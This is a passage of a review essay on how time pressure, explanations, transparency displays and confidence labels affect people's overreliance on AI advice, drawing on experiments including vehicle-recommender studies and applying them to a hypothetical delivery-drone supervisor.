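When the advice was shown with the puzzle, overreliance rose from 41% to 59%, and this time the rise was statistically significant. Yet these people's scores fell by only 3 points, while the scores of people without AI fell by 15. The overreliance rate covers only the 40% of puzzles on which the AI didn't give the best answer, so a rise of 18 percentage points affects about 7 puzzles in 100. On half of those puzzles, the AI's answer still earned half a point. The same behaviour would do more harm in a job where second-best advice is dangerous.

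Swaroop and colleagues attribute the rise to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it with effort. Someone short of time may stop adjusting while their answer is still close to the AI's. But participants may also have sensibly chosen to rely on the AI. They were trying to treat as many aliens as possible, and copying the AI every time would have scored 70%, compared with 51% for people working under time pressure without the AI.

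The three published measures (score, time and overreliance) do not include how often people accepted the best advice, so it is unclear whether participants became worse at telling good advice from bad or just more willing to agree with all of it. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, the first is a loss of sensitivity (d′) and the second is a change in bias (c). A clearer explanation might restore lost sensitivity, but it might not help if the time limit only made people more willing to agree.

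People who overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, though personality questionnaires barely predicted who they would be. The half who overrelied least scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without AI, with or without a time limit. This is partly true by definition, because rejecting bad advice raises the score, but the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the second ten.

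### Time to look and time to reconsider

Another experiment seems to contradict this result. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning problems and asked them to estimate counts. Everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers separately limited the time for the first answer and the time to weigh the suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to weigh its suggestion. The effect of the earlier limit depended on the task, and participants tended to keep their first answers.

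A tight time limit made people follow the AI more in one experiment and less in the other, probably because the experiments differed in whose answer came first. People in a hurry tended to stay with the answer they already had, since replacing it took work. That was the AI's answer when the advice appeared with the puzzle, and their own when they had answered before seeing the advice. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with both results.

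In Swaroop's experiment, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were under time pressure in both phases, so their small rise in overreliance, from 36% to 44%, can't be attributed to either phase. Some may have rushed the puzzle and reached the AI's wrong answer on their own.

The order also matters for our delivery drone. A supervisor who reads "diverting to Site B" before thinking about the flight takes Site B as the starting point, and may accept it even if the wind sensor is broken. A supervisor who has already decided that the drone should continue to the garden, and then has 3 seconds to consider the drone's plan to divert, may reject it even if the battery is failing. A designer who knows only that time pressure causes overreliance would prepare for the first mistake but overlook the second.

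Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited only how long participants could see the faces. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds per pair and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again with no deadline. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants this.

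The system's verdict raised people's accuracy from about 63% to 78% after a 2-second look and from about 68% to 80% after a 10-second look. After the shorter look, the gain was larger and people changed their answers more often, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%. Their first answers were also worse, so the system disagreed with them more often, which may explain the extra changes even if the hurry didn't make them more trusting.

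At every time limit, people did worse than the system would have done alone. This may be because they were only slightly better than chance at knowing when to defer to it. By a rough calculation from the published counts, participants who disagreed with the system deferred about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen the system's errors from the face pairs that were hardest for a real recognition program, so these pairs may have been hard for people too. Participants also had to check the system's verdict from memory, because the faces were no longer visible.

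Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors after a shorter look. On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell from the first answer to the second by 44% after a 2-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, which gave 258 decisions per limit across all participants. An earlier run with an easier set of faces also showed the expected pattern, but it was not significant either. The experiment therefore does not settle whether a shorter look makes people accept more errors. Such errors are generally hard to study because a more accurate AI makes fewer of them.

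### Explanations against the clock

Unlike these experiments, which vary the time but not the explanation, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) varied both. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people working alone get right only about 55% of the time. They answered, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw the words that LIME, the local surrogate method, had picked out as important. A third group saw the verdict and a reason written by ChatGPT. These reasons were not faithful, because ChatGPT had been asked to justify the verdict and could have justified the opposite one just as easily.

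Each person judged eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure. In one set, they earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the third, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

The researchers counted how often right advice led people to correct a wrong first answer, and how often people kept a right first answer against wrong advice. The 30-second limit significantly reduced both when the advice came with written reasons, and reduced them less when it came with highlighted words. When the advice came without an explanation, the limit made little difference to how often people took right advice but made them worse at resisting wrong advice. Across all the conditions analysed together, the limit had a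 clearer effect on resisting wrong advice than on taking right advice.

Haduong and Smith suggest that people relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry, but the fall in both measures looks more like a loss of sensitivity. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." If everyone had done that, they would have corrected more of their own mistakes whenever the AI was right. Without time pressure, the written reasons had improved both measures, so the time limit removed their benefit.

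The participants didn't run out of time. With a 30-second limit, they averaged 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 seconds when there was no limit. Seeing the clock seems to have hurried them more than necessary. That complicates the advice to show an on-the-loop supervisor how many seconds remain. The supervisor needs to know the deadline, but a running countdown might encourage a snap decision when there is still time to think. Showing the countdown only for the last few seconds might be a reasonable compromise and would be easy to test.

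The threat of losing money, by contrast, made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra care makes little difference on a task that people can barely do. Companies also wouldn't deploy an adviser that is right only half the time. Such an adviser suits an experiment because accepting all of its advice scores as badly as rejecting all of it, but the experiment can't show how people treat a system that has been right for months.

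Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) set a much shorter deadline in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 36 cadets and officers at a Belgian military academy, who weren't professional drone pilots, to decide whether a drone should attack. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to answer, and the program moved on if they didn't. Sometimes an AI recommended a choice after they had read the scenario.

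Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, in 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and in 60% of the moral dilemmas, where an attack could harm civilians but holding back could endanger allies. The researchers report no effect of time or advice on how often people attacked, although they had predicted that people with less time would rely more on the AI and decide differently. Reliance could still have changed, because if the AI recommended attacking in some dilemmas and holding back in others, people could have followed it more often without changing the overall rate.

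Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. The differences are small, but both are a concern for anyone who relies on a hurried human to take responsibility for a machine's proposal.

### What an explanation costs to read

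The experiments described so far measured people's decisions under a time limit. Other experiments measured how long people spent on the explanations when there was no limit, which shows the time that a limit would reduce.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw the prediction of an AI that was right in 73% of cases, and answered again. Some saw no explanation. The others saw the importance of each factor, with the same information presented as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. Compared with no explanation, highlighting made the second decision take about 1.9 times as long, the chart 3.2 times and the text 4 times.

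However, many people didn't read the AI's advice and explanation closely, spending less than 5 seconds on them in 45% of cases. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who were shown this instruction, 87% missed it, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, which gave them little reason to read on. In general, people took about half as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

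Skimming didn't seem to reduce accuracy. People who took less than 2 seconds over the second decision were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The slow decisions may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that reading is useless. But designers can't assume that an explanation helped just because it was on the screen. A drone supervisor who agrees with the diversion to Site B will probably not read far enough to notice that the stated wind speed is impossible.

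The layout of an explanation can reduce the time it adds to a decision. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, asked 44 people to watch short videos filmed from someone's head and imagine being that person. An AI then recommended an action on a simulated smartwatch, such as opening a playlist. People took about 4.6 seconds longer to accept or dismiss the recommendation when it came with an explanation in ordinary sentences than when it came with none. The extra time fell to about 1.9 seconds when the explanation gave the goal, activity, object and location as short labelled items with icons.

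In the earlier fan-out example, one supervisor can handle five drones that each need 15 seconds. Adding 1.9 seconds per drone lowers that number to 4.6, and adding 4.6 seconds lowers it to 4.1, so even the shorter delay reduces the number of whole drones the supervisor can handle from five to four.

The labelled items also raised acceptance by about 7 percentage points compared with no explanation. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the accepted recommendations were good, so the rise could be an improvement or a new source of overreliance. They also tested a version that showed the explanation automatically only when the AI's confidence was low and otherwise put it behind a button. Participants were still slower with this version than with no explanation, and 30 of the 44 complained about the extra effort.

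A fluent explanation may persuade people without informing them. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a school pupil would pass a class. The predictions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model since overtaken by newer ones, were right about 67% to 76% of the time. Participants saw the model's prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

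The reasons did not significantly affect accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral reason than with none, but the extra agreement seems to have been with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. The researchers hadn't planned that breakdown in advance. The pattern is consistent with a change in bias, in which a reason makes people agree with the AI more often without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

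The extremely persuasive reasons didn't increase agreement compared with the neutral ones, and people took longer to answer after them. The text appeared word by word, and Marusich and colleagues started timing only once all of it was shown, so the full delay was longer than the one they measured. They also set no time limit, so they didn't test whether a persuasive reason has more influence on someone who can read only the first line.

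In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) studied how early a system must give a simple explanation for people to use it. In their computer game, 17 people steered a figure between three lanes to collect coins of whichever colour a one-word cue named. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue and reported a moderate mental workload. The researchers interpreted the response time as support for their earlier model, which predicted that people need about 3 seconds.

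The support is weak because every cue came with the same timing, and finding the best moment would have required comparing earlier and later cues. "Red" is also an instruction rather than a reason, and an average of 2.58 seconds implies that some responses took longer than 3 seconds. The figure is better read as a minimum, because if people need over 2 seconds to act on a single familiar word, a supervisor will need much longer to read why the drone is diverting and decide whether the reason is sound.

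### Making people decide first

If people anchor on advice, one remedy is to hide it until they have formed a view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an answer. According to Spillner and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. The experiment did not include explicit time pressure.

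In the alien puzzles with a 60-second limit, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice adopted 44% of its second-best and wrong recommendations, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice immediately. But answering first took about a third longer (55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41) and did not clearly improve overall scores.

The extra time may be worthwhile for some people. Swaroop and colleagues examined the group that got advice first on some puzzles and second on others. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the people most prone to overreliance scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came second. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, but it suggests that a system could identify people who tend to agree too readily and slow them down only on difficult cases, without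 slowing anyone else.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. In three experiments without a time limit, people compared faces with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict. They did so for 27% of the pairs and then tended to follow it, but were no more accurate overall than when the verdict was always visible. In the second, 77 people always saw the verdict but could also ask for a rating of how similar the faces were. They mostly asked when they already doubted the AI, and then often rejected advice that was right.

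The third experiment, with 86 people, comes closest to deciding first. Participants gave an answer, and the AI's verdict appeared only if it disagreed. They could then keep their answer or change it. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but at the cost of more underreliance. The size and even the direction of that trade depend on which decisions we count. These percentages follow from the published breakdown:

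| | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of those shown | 28% | 16% |
| Right verdicts rejected, of those shown | 6% | 41% |
| Final answers that matched a wrong verdict, shown or not | 28% | 38% |
| Final answers that went against a right verdict, shown or not | 6% | 4% |
| All final answers correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The first two rows match the researchers' conclusion. In the delayed version, people accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts they saw and rejected far more of the right ones. But every verdict they saw in that version contradicted an answer they had just given. When the verdict is always visible, most right verdicts confirm what people would have answered anyway, so few people reject them. The two percentages in each of those rows therefore describe different kinds of cases.

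The next two rows count every pair, and the pattern reverses. With the delayed verdict, people agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The main reason is that about 26% of first answers already matched the AI's wrong verdict. The system gave no response in those cases, so the mistakes went uncorrected. Some people who had first answered correctly also switched to the wrong answer when the AI contradicted them.

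The same figures suggest that there may have been little anchoring to reduce. People who had not yet seen the AI's wrong verdict gave the same wrong answer 26% of the time, and people who saw it alongside the faces did so 28% of the time. Each version contained only 258 pairs that the AI got wrong, so these rates are imprecise. Still, deciding before seeing the AI's verdict can't reduce anchoring much where there is little of it, as may be the case when people have plenty of time and are good at the task.

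Showing no message when the supervisor and the software agree would be a particular risk for the drone company. Suppose both independently pick Site B, and neither has information about the football match there. No message appears, and the supervisor takes that as confirmation. The design catches mistakes only when the person and the software make different ones, so it works best when they have different information.

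Deciding first also takes longer than a 12-second veto allows, and an on-the-loop supervisor usually learns of a diversion only after the drone has chosen it. The company could instead have a supervisor choose an emergency site for each stretch of the route before take-off, when there is time to check a map and see whether any football matches are scheduled nearby. If the drone later had to land, the screen could show the supervisor's site beside the drone's and mark any difference. The supervisor would then have an independent judgement to compare with the drone's, even in the last few seconds.

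## Laboratory experiments on directing uncrewed vehicles

A supervisor who questions a drone's diversion can check it against a map, a weather reading or a camera view. Most of the general tasks described so far didn't allow such checks. For example, people can't look up whether a hotel review is genuine. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have built a task that does allow them and reused it with small changes in a series of experiments, so the results are easier to compare with one another than those of unrelated studies.

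### Choosing between two vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each directed vehicles on 200 simulated missions. On every mission, a map showed an area to search and two uncrewed vehicles, which could be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. The student had to send the better one. Which vehicle was better depended on its travel time, how easily outsiders could discover it, and its fuel use. Lower figures were better on all three, and percentages on the screen showed the weight of each. The map also marked conditions such as rain, which changed a vehicle's figures only if they lay on its route.

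For each mission, a program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and a missing answer counted as wrong. After each mission, they learned whether the Recommender's proposal and their own choice had been right. For example, if arrival time carries 80% of the weight in the decision, and Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes while Vehicle 2 needs 24, rain that adds 10 minutes to Vehicle 1's route makes Vehicle 2 the better choice. If the Recommender has overlooked the rain, it proposes Vehicle 1.

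The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had missed a condition on a route or miscalculated its effect. It made the same kinds of mistake on 10% of the missions where its advice was right, but these were too small to make the advice wrong. Students therefore couldn't simply reject Plan A whenever they spotted an error.

Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high. In the low version, a table showed which figures the Recommender treated as most important. In the high version, the table also marked which vehicle it rated better on each figure, and bar charts showed the original value, a symbol for every condition the Recommender had taken into account, and the amount it had added or subtracted. A green outline marked the better bar in each chart. In SAT terms, the high version added levels 2 and 3 to level 1. In the example, the chart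 would show 20 minutes for Vehicle 1 and no rain symbol, although the map showed rain on the route. A student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map, but with low transparency the student had to work out the whole answer.

### Telling good advice from bad

The simplest comparison comes from the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
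|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Correct choices per 100 missions (calculated) | 81.75 | 86.5 |
| Average time for a correct choice | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

One summary table in the paper appears to swap the hit rates, but the figures for each group and the statistical tests agree with the rates shown here.

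High transparency led to 4.75 more correct choices per 100 missions. Of these, 4.5 came from accepting more of the 75 right recommendations, and 0.25 came from rejecting more of the 25 wrong ones. High transparency therefore reduced underreliance but left overreliance almost unchanged.

Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c), the signal detection measures mentioned earlier, separate better judgement of the advice from a greater readiness to agree. Both start from the hit rate, H, and the share of wrong advice that people accept, F, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

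d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that a person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of zero means no leaning either way, and here a negative value means a leaning towards agreement. With low transparency, H is 0.85 and F is 0.28:

d′ = 1.04 − (−0.58) = 1.62

c = −½ × (1.04 − 0.58) = −0.23

With high transparency, H is 0.91 and F is 0.27, so d′ rises to 1.95 and c moves to −0.36. The paper's averages are 1.79 and 2.18 for d′, and −0.23 and −0.40 for c. They differ from the values calculated here because the researchers calculated both measures for each student before averaging. The z function stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so averaging individual values gives a different result from calculating one value from the average rates. With both methods, discrimination improved and the tendency to agree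 increased.

The two changes had opposite effects on the correct rejection rate, which rose only from 72% to 73%. The formulas imply that students would have rejected about 77% of the wrong advice if only d′ had changed, and about 67% if only c had changed. The fuller display therefore helped students tell which advice was wrong, but they also became more inclined to agree, which offset nearly all of the gain in correct rejections.

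Leaning towards agreement was not necessarily a mistake, because some leaning raises the score when three in four recommendations are right and both kinds of error count equally. Given the students' sensitivity under high transparency, a c of about −0.56 would have produced the most correct choices, so by this standard they still agreed slightly too rarely. The best value of c changes if accepting a wrong plan is worse than rejecting a right one.

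Students were also faster with high transparency, even though it added information to the screen, and they rated their workload slightly lower. The charts showed the results of calculations that students would otherwise have done in their heads. But a chart with green outlines is easy to copy without checking, which may explain why agreement rose.

The benefit of the advice itself is less clear. In 20 practice missions without it, the same group had chosen correctly 84% of the time, no worse than their later score with low transparency. This comparison is rough because the practice came first and everyone then had at least 100 missions to improve.

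### What confidence information changed

The other 67 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers told them that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the recommendations were right exactly that often. Real systems are rarely so well calibrated, so this was a favourable test of the labels.

The labels had no overall effect. Students who had them were no more accurate, faster or more trusting than students who didn't. They did not ignore the labels, though, as their behaviour on the two kinds of mission shows:

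| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct choice | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Correct choices (calculated) | 82% | 88% |

The "highly confident" label made students quicker and more willing to agree, and the "somewhat confident" label made them slower and less willing. Average c was −0.53 on "highly confident" missions and −0.23 on "somewhat confident" ones, while d′ hardly differed. The label therefore changed how willing students were to accept the advice but did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong. Because half of the missions carried each label, the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

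On missions with recommendations labelled highly confident, students who judged each one scored 88%, slightly less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting them all unread. On missions with less confident recommendations, they scored 82%, while accepting everything would have scored only 60%. A busy supervisor could reasonably use such labels to decide where to spend time, but would then be least likely to catch highly confident errors. Students accepted 36% of those errors, and someone who followed the label alone would accept them all.

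A less confident label made students more inclined to disagree, by a similar amount whichever display they had. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the labels and the charts to work together, with low confidence prompting students to study the charts at the right moments, but they found no such effect.

Other experiments on confidence information have had conflicting results, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest why. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on the aircraft when a graph showed the system's current confidence. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite usually worked. In the vehicle task, advice with the weaker label was still right more than half the time. Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019) gave people graded confidence on whether a picture contained more orange or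 blue dots, as a rating, as odds or as a percentage, and found no benefit. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found a benefit from alarms with several grades of certainty, but their participants also had another task to do by hand. Confidence information may help more when people have no time to check everything, which the vehicle experiment could not test because the students did one thing at a time.

### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

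In the 2024 experiment, students took 11 to 12 seconds on average to reach a correct choice, so the 25-second limit left most of them with time to spare. Tatasciore and Loft compared that limit with a 12-second one in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. The shorter limit is close to the time people choose to take when allowed longer. If the students' average times in the 2024 experiment followed a normal curve, nearly half would have averaged more than 12 seconds with low transparency, and about a third with high transparency.

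People used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload with a 12-second limit than with a 25-second one. High transparency improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit, even though the charts save about a second. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information itself. In an earlier experiment in the series, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) similarly found that transparency did not offset the negative effects of adding a second task.

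A display that shows the battery calculation would therefore be worth having for the drone supervisor with 12 seconds to cancel a landing at Site B, but it would not make up for the late notice. The experiment provides no evidence that a better chart would let supervisors decide as well in 12 seconds as they would in 25.

### When the advice is usually right

People's experience of a system also affects how closely they read its reasons. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a Recommender that was correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants had up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions. Everyone saw the Recommender's final figures for each vehicle, and half also saw which conditions it had counted and how much each condition had added or subtracted.

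The researchers used a stricter standard for a hit than in the other experiments: participants had to accept the right plan and also say correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. This excluded cases in which someone accepted a sound plan by luck, without noticing a mistake in the arithmetic.

When people couldn't see how the Recommender reached its figures, they achieved fewer hits with the less reliable version than with the more reliable one. Reliability made no significant difference to hits when they could see the working. They didn't have to reject good advice just because earlier advice had been bad. They also made correct decisions faster, in an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18.

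Seeing the working brought no comparable reduction in overreliance. People who saw it correctly rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one, about the same as the 67% rejected by people who used the more reliable version without the working. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked less closely once they had learned that the Recommender was usually right, but without eye tracking they could not tell whether people failed to look or looked and failed to understand. The rates for the more reliable version rest on few cases, because at most 12 of its 120 missions contained faulty information.

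Each update that removed errors from the drone company's software would make the remaining ones harder for supervisors to catch, however good the display. The company would not detect this problem from trust ratings. In this experiment, the ratings rose and fell with the Recommender's reliability and were no higher among people who could see its reasoning.

### Information without a recommendation

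If people stop checking because they can copy an answer, a designer might show the calculations and leave out the answer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. One group saw only the map, the weights and the conditions. A second group also saw charts of the system's final figures, and a third saw how the system had calculated them. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

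Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Those who had charts as well as a recommendation chose correctly on 91%, which is better than the Recommender would have done alone. This may be because everything they needed to check the advice stayed on the screen, unlike the faces in the experiment by Hua and colleagues.

Students examined the charts slightly more carefully when there was no recommendation. They judged correctly whether the charts were accurate on 94% of missions, compared with 93% when a recommendation was present. But in planned comparisons, the charts improved students' choices only when a recommendation came with them. That result is tentative because the difference in benefit between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

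Correct decisions took students 14.2 seconds without charts, 19.9 with charts of the final figures, and 15.7 with charts that also showed the working. Showing the working probably saved time because students could compare each symbol with the map instead of repeating the sum. Students with charts may have been slower partly because, unlike the group without charts, they had to say after each mission whether the information was accurate, and so had a reason to check it.

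Whether more transparency saves time therefore depends on which displays are compared. In the 2024 experiment, participants were faster with the display that included the working than with a sparse one. In this experiment, participants were faster with the working than with a partly explained display, but not faster than with no charts at all.

### Letting people ask for more

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, reasoned that people would study the charts showing the Recommender's working more closely if they had asked for them than if the charts were always shown. They tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time.

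Students asked for high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and carried no penalty. In the second, 24% of students never asked and 14% always did. Those who varied their choice in the first experiment asked more often on missions they had already rated as difficult, which seems sensible. But the stakes made no significant difference. Students asked for it on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus, and on 37% of the others.

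Choosing did not make them more accurate than having either display permanently. An on-the-loop supervisor would have even less reason to ask, since a request takes attention away from the other drones. Putting the full reason one click away, as suggested earlier, saves reading time, but designers should assume that people will often not open it, including when much is at stake.

The permanent charts also performed worse here than before. Neither experiment found a significant overall gain in sensitivity from high transparency. In the second, students who first saw the charts in the last of three blocks of missions, after more practice, did show a gain, but those who started with the charts did not. People may need to use this kind of display for an hour or more before it helps them, in which case experiments with brief training could underestimate its benefit.

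The researchers combined six of their own experiments to see whether these weaker results overturned the earlier ones. On average, high transparency improved hit rates and sensitivity, shortened decision times, lowered reported workload and raised trust. It also increased the tendency to agree with the advice, and it did not improve correct rejections. The series gives fairly consistent evidence that fuller information helps people use more of the good advice they receive. Fuller information did not clearly increase the share of wrong advice that people rejected in any of the experiments described here.

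### Errors that a display can reveal

Even that record depends on how the task produces errors. The Recommender's mistakes are always in its arithmetic, which the charts show accurately, and the map and the messages beside it are always correct. A wrong recommendation therefore comes with a visible discrepancy, such as a missing rain symbol or a 10 where the map has a 14. With the delivery drone's broken wind sensor, however, the chart would show a false headwind correctly added into the total, and a supervisor could detect the fault only with information from another source.

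Rejecting the advice is also unusually safe because there are only two vehicles, so if Plan A is wrong, Plan B must be right. A drone supervisor who rejects a recommended site, by contrast, may pick a worse one.

The largest difference is how often errors occur. In the series, advice was wrong, or based on faulty information, on roughly 10% to 35% of missions, because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure how often people correctly reject it. A commercial delivery service would need a program with a much lower error rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed diversions are wrong, and that supervisors behave as the students did with high transparency, accepting 91% of right advice and rejecting 73% of wrong advice. They would catch about 7 of the 10 errors but cancel 89 sound diversions, roughly 12 for each error caught. Their decisions would be right 91% of the time, compared with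 99% if they accepted every diversion.

Supervisors would not keep behaving like that, because they would notice that the drones were nearly always right and begin to agree with them more often. They would then cancel fewer sound diversions but also accept more bad ones. The change between 65% and 90% reliability suggests this, but it is no basis for predicting what would happen at 99%. Prediction is harder still because the students learned of their mistakes after every mission and could adjust, while a supervisor who wrongly cancels a diversion may never learn that it was sound.

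### Conflicting results from other vehicle experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) and *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) tested transparency on people directing several vehicles before the Australian task did. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in both experiments, transparency helped people use advice more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Both research teams included creators of the SAT model, so the Australian results are important as independent support.

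These two experiments also tested statements about uncertainty in the surroundings, for instance that it was unknown how much fog would slow a vehicle. Adding such statements to a transparent display could increase the share of correct advice that people accepted. Unlike a confidence label such as "somewhat confident", these statements name the uncertain input, so a supervisor knows what to check.

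Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Effect of Automation Transparency in the Management of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. With more transparency, people rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from right advice. Loft worked on both this experiment and the later series, so different laboratories don't fully explain the disagreement. Tatasciore and colleagues take the result as a sign that people don't always process the extra information well enough to check the advice. The format may also matter. Gegoff and colleagues note that some earlier vehicle studies used text or complicated graphics, while their own charts used simple symbols.

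A US Army experiment suggests that the content of a single added line can be decisive. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people guide a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one drone and one uncrewed ground vehicle through a simulated city. A program called RoboLeader proposed detours around possible dangers while participants watched camera views for threats and read messages from a commander, some of which reported that a danger on the route had cleared. Six of the program's 18 proposals were wrong, and participants could recognise these from the commander's messages.

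Participants saw one of three versions of each proposal. The table shows how many of the six wrong proposals they accepted:

| What the message contained | Wrong proposals accepted, of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed detour | 3.25 | 54% |
| The detour and the reason for it | 1.14 | 19% |
| The detour, the reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 44% |

Showing the reason cut overreliance by almost two-thirds, a far larger effect on wrong advice than any in the Australian series. Participants had other work to do, and naming a danger probably helped them see which of the commander's messages to compare with the proposal. Six of the eight people who accepted every wrong proposal had seen no reasons.

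Adding the age of the information undid most of the gain. A report from six hours ago deserves less weight than one from an hour ago, but participants had no rule for how quickly such reports go out of date. Wright and colleagues conclude that ambiguous information encouraged complacency, because people who couldn't resolve the doubt let the program decide. The result matched their prediction that too much information would have this effect, but each group had only 20 people.

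A second experiment gave participants information about the proposed detour as well as the original route. Giving reasons had little effect on complacency in this experiment, and differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation seems to help most when it supplies information the operator lacks and can use. If the drone supervisor already has a live wind map, the words "strong headwind" add little. If the message also shows that the battery reading is 40 seconds old, it should make clear whether that is too old to rely on.

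Participants in the convoy experiment had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, but the simulation then paused until they decided. The experiment therefore did not test hurried decisions, even though it gave participants many tasks.

### Watching a swarm

In all these experiments, the vehicles waited for an answer. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) instead studied on-the-loop supervision. Their system, DroneResponse, coordinates several drones in a search for a missing person. A drone that detects mist flies lower and slower to keep its camera useful, and one that detects a person stops searching and follows them. The drones also return or land when their batteries run low, and are meant to plan routes around places such as hospitals and stadiums.

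In the first design, an explanation automatically appeared on the screen whenever a drone changed its behaviour. It gave the event, the drone's response, the reason for it, and technical details such as the new speed and altitude. The operator could use buttons to acknowledge, suspend or adjust the behaviour. A single such explanation covers all three SAT levels and is easy enough to follow.

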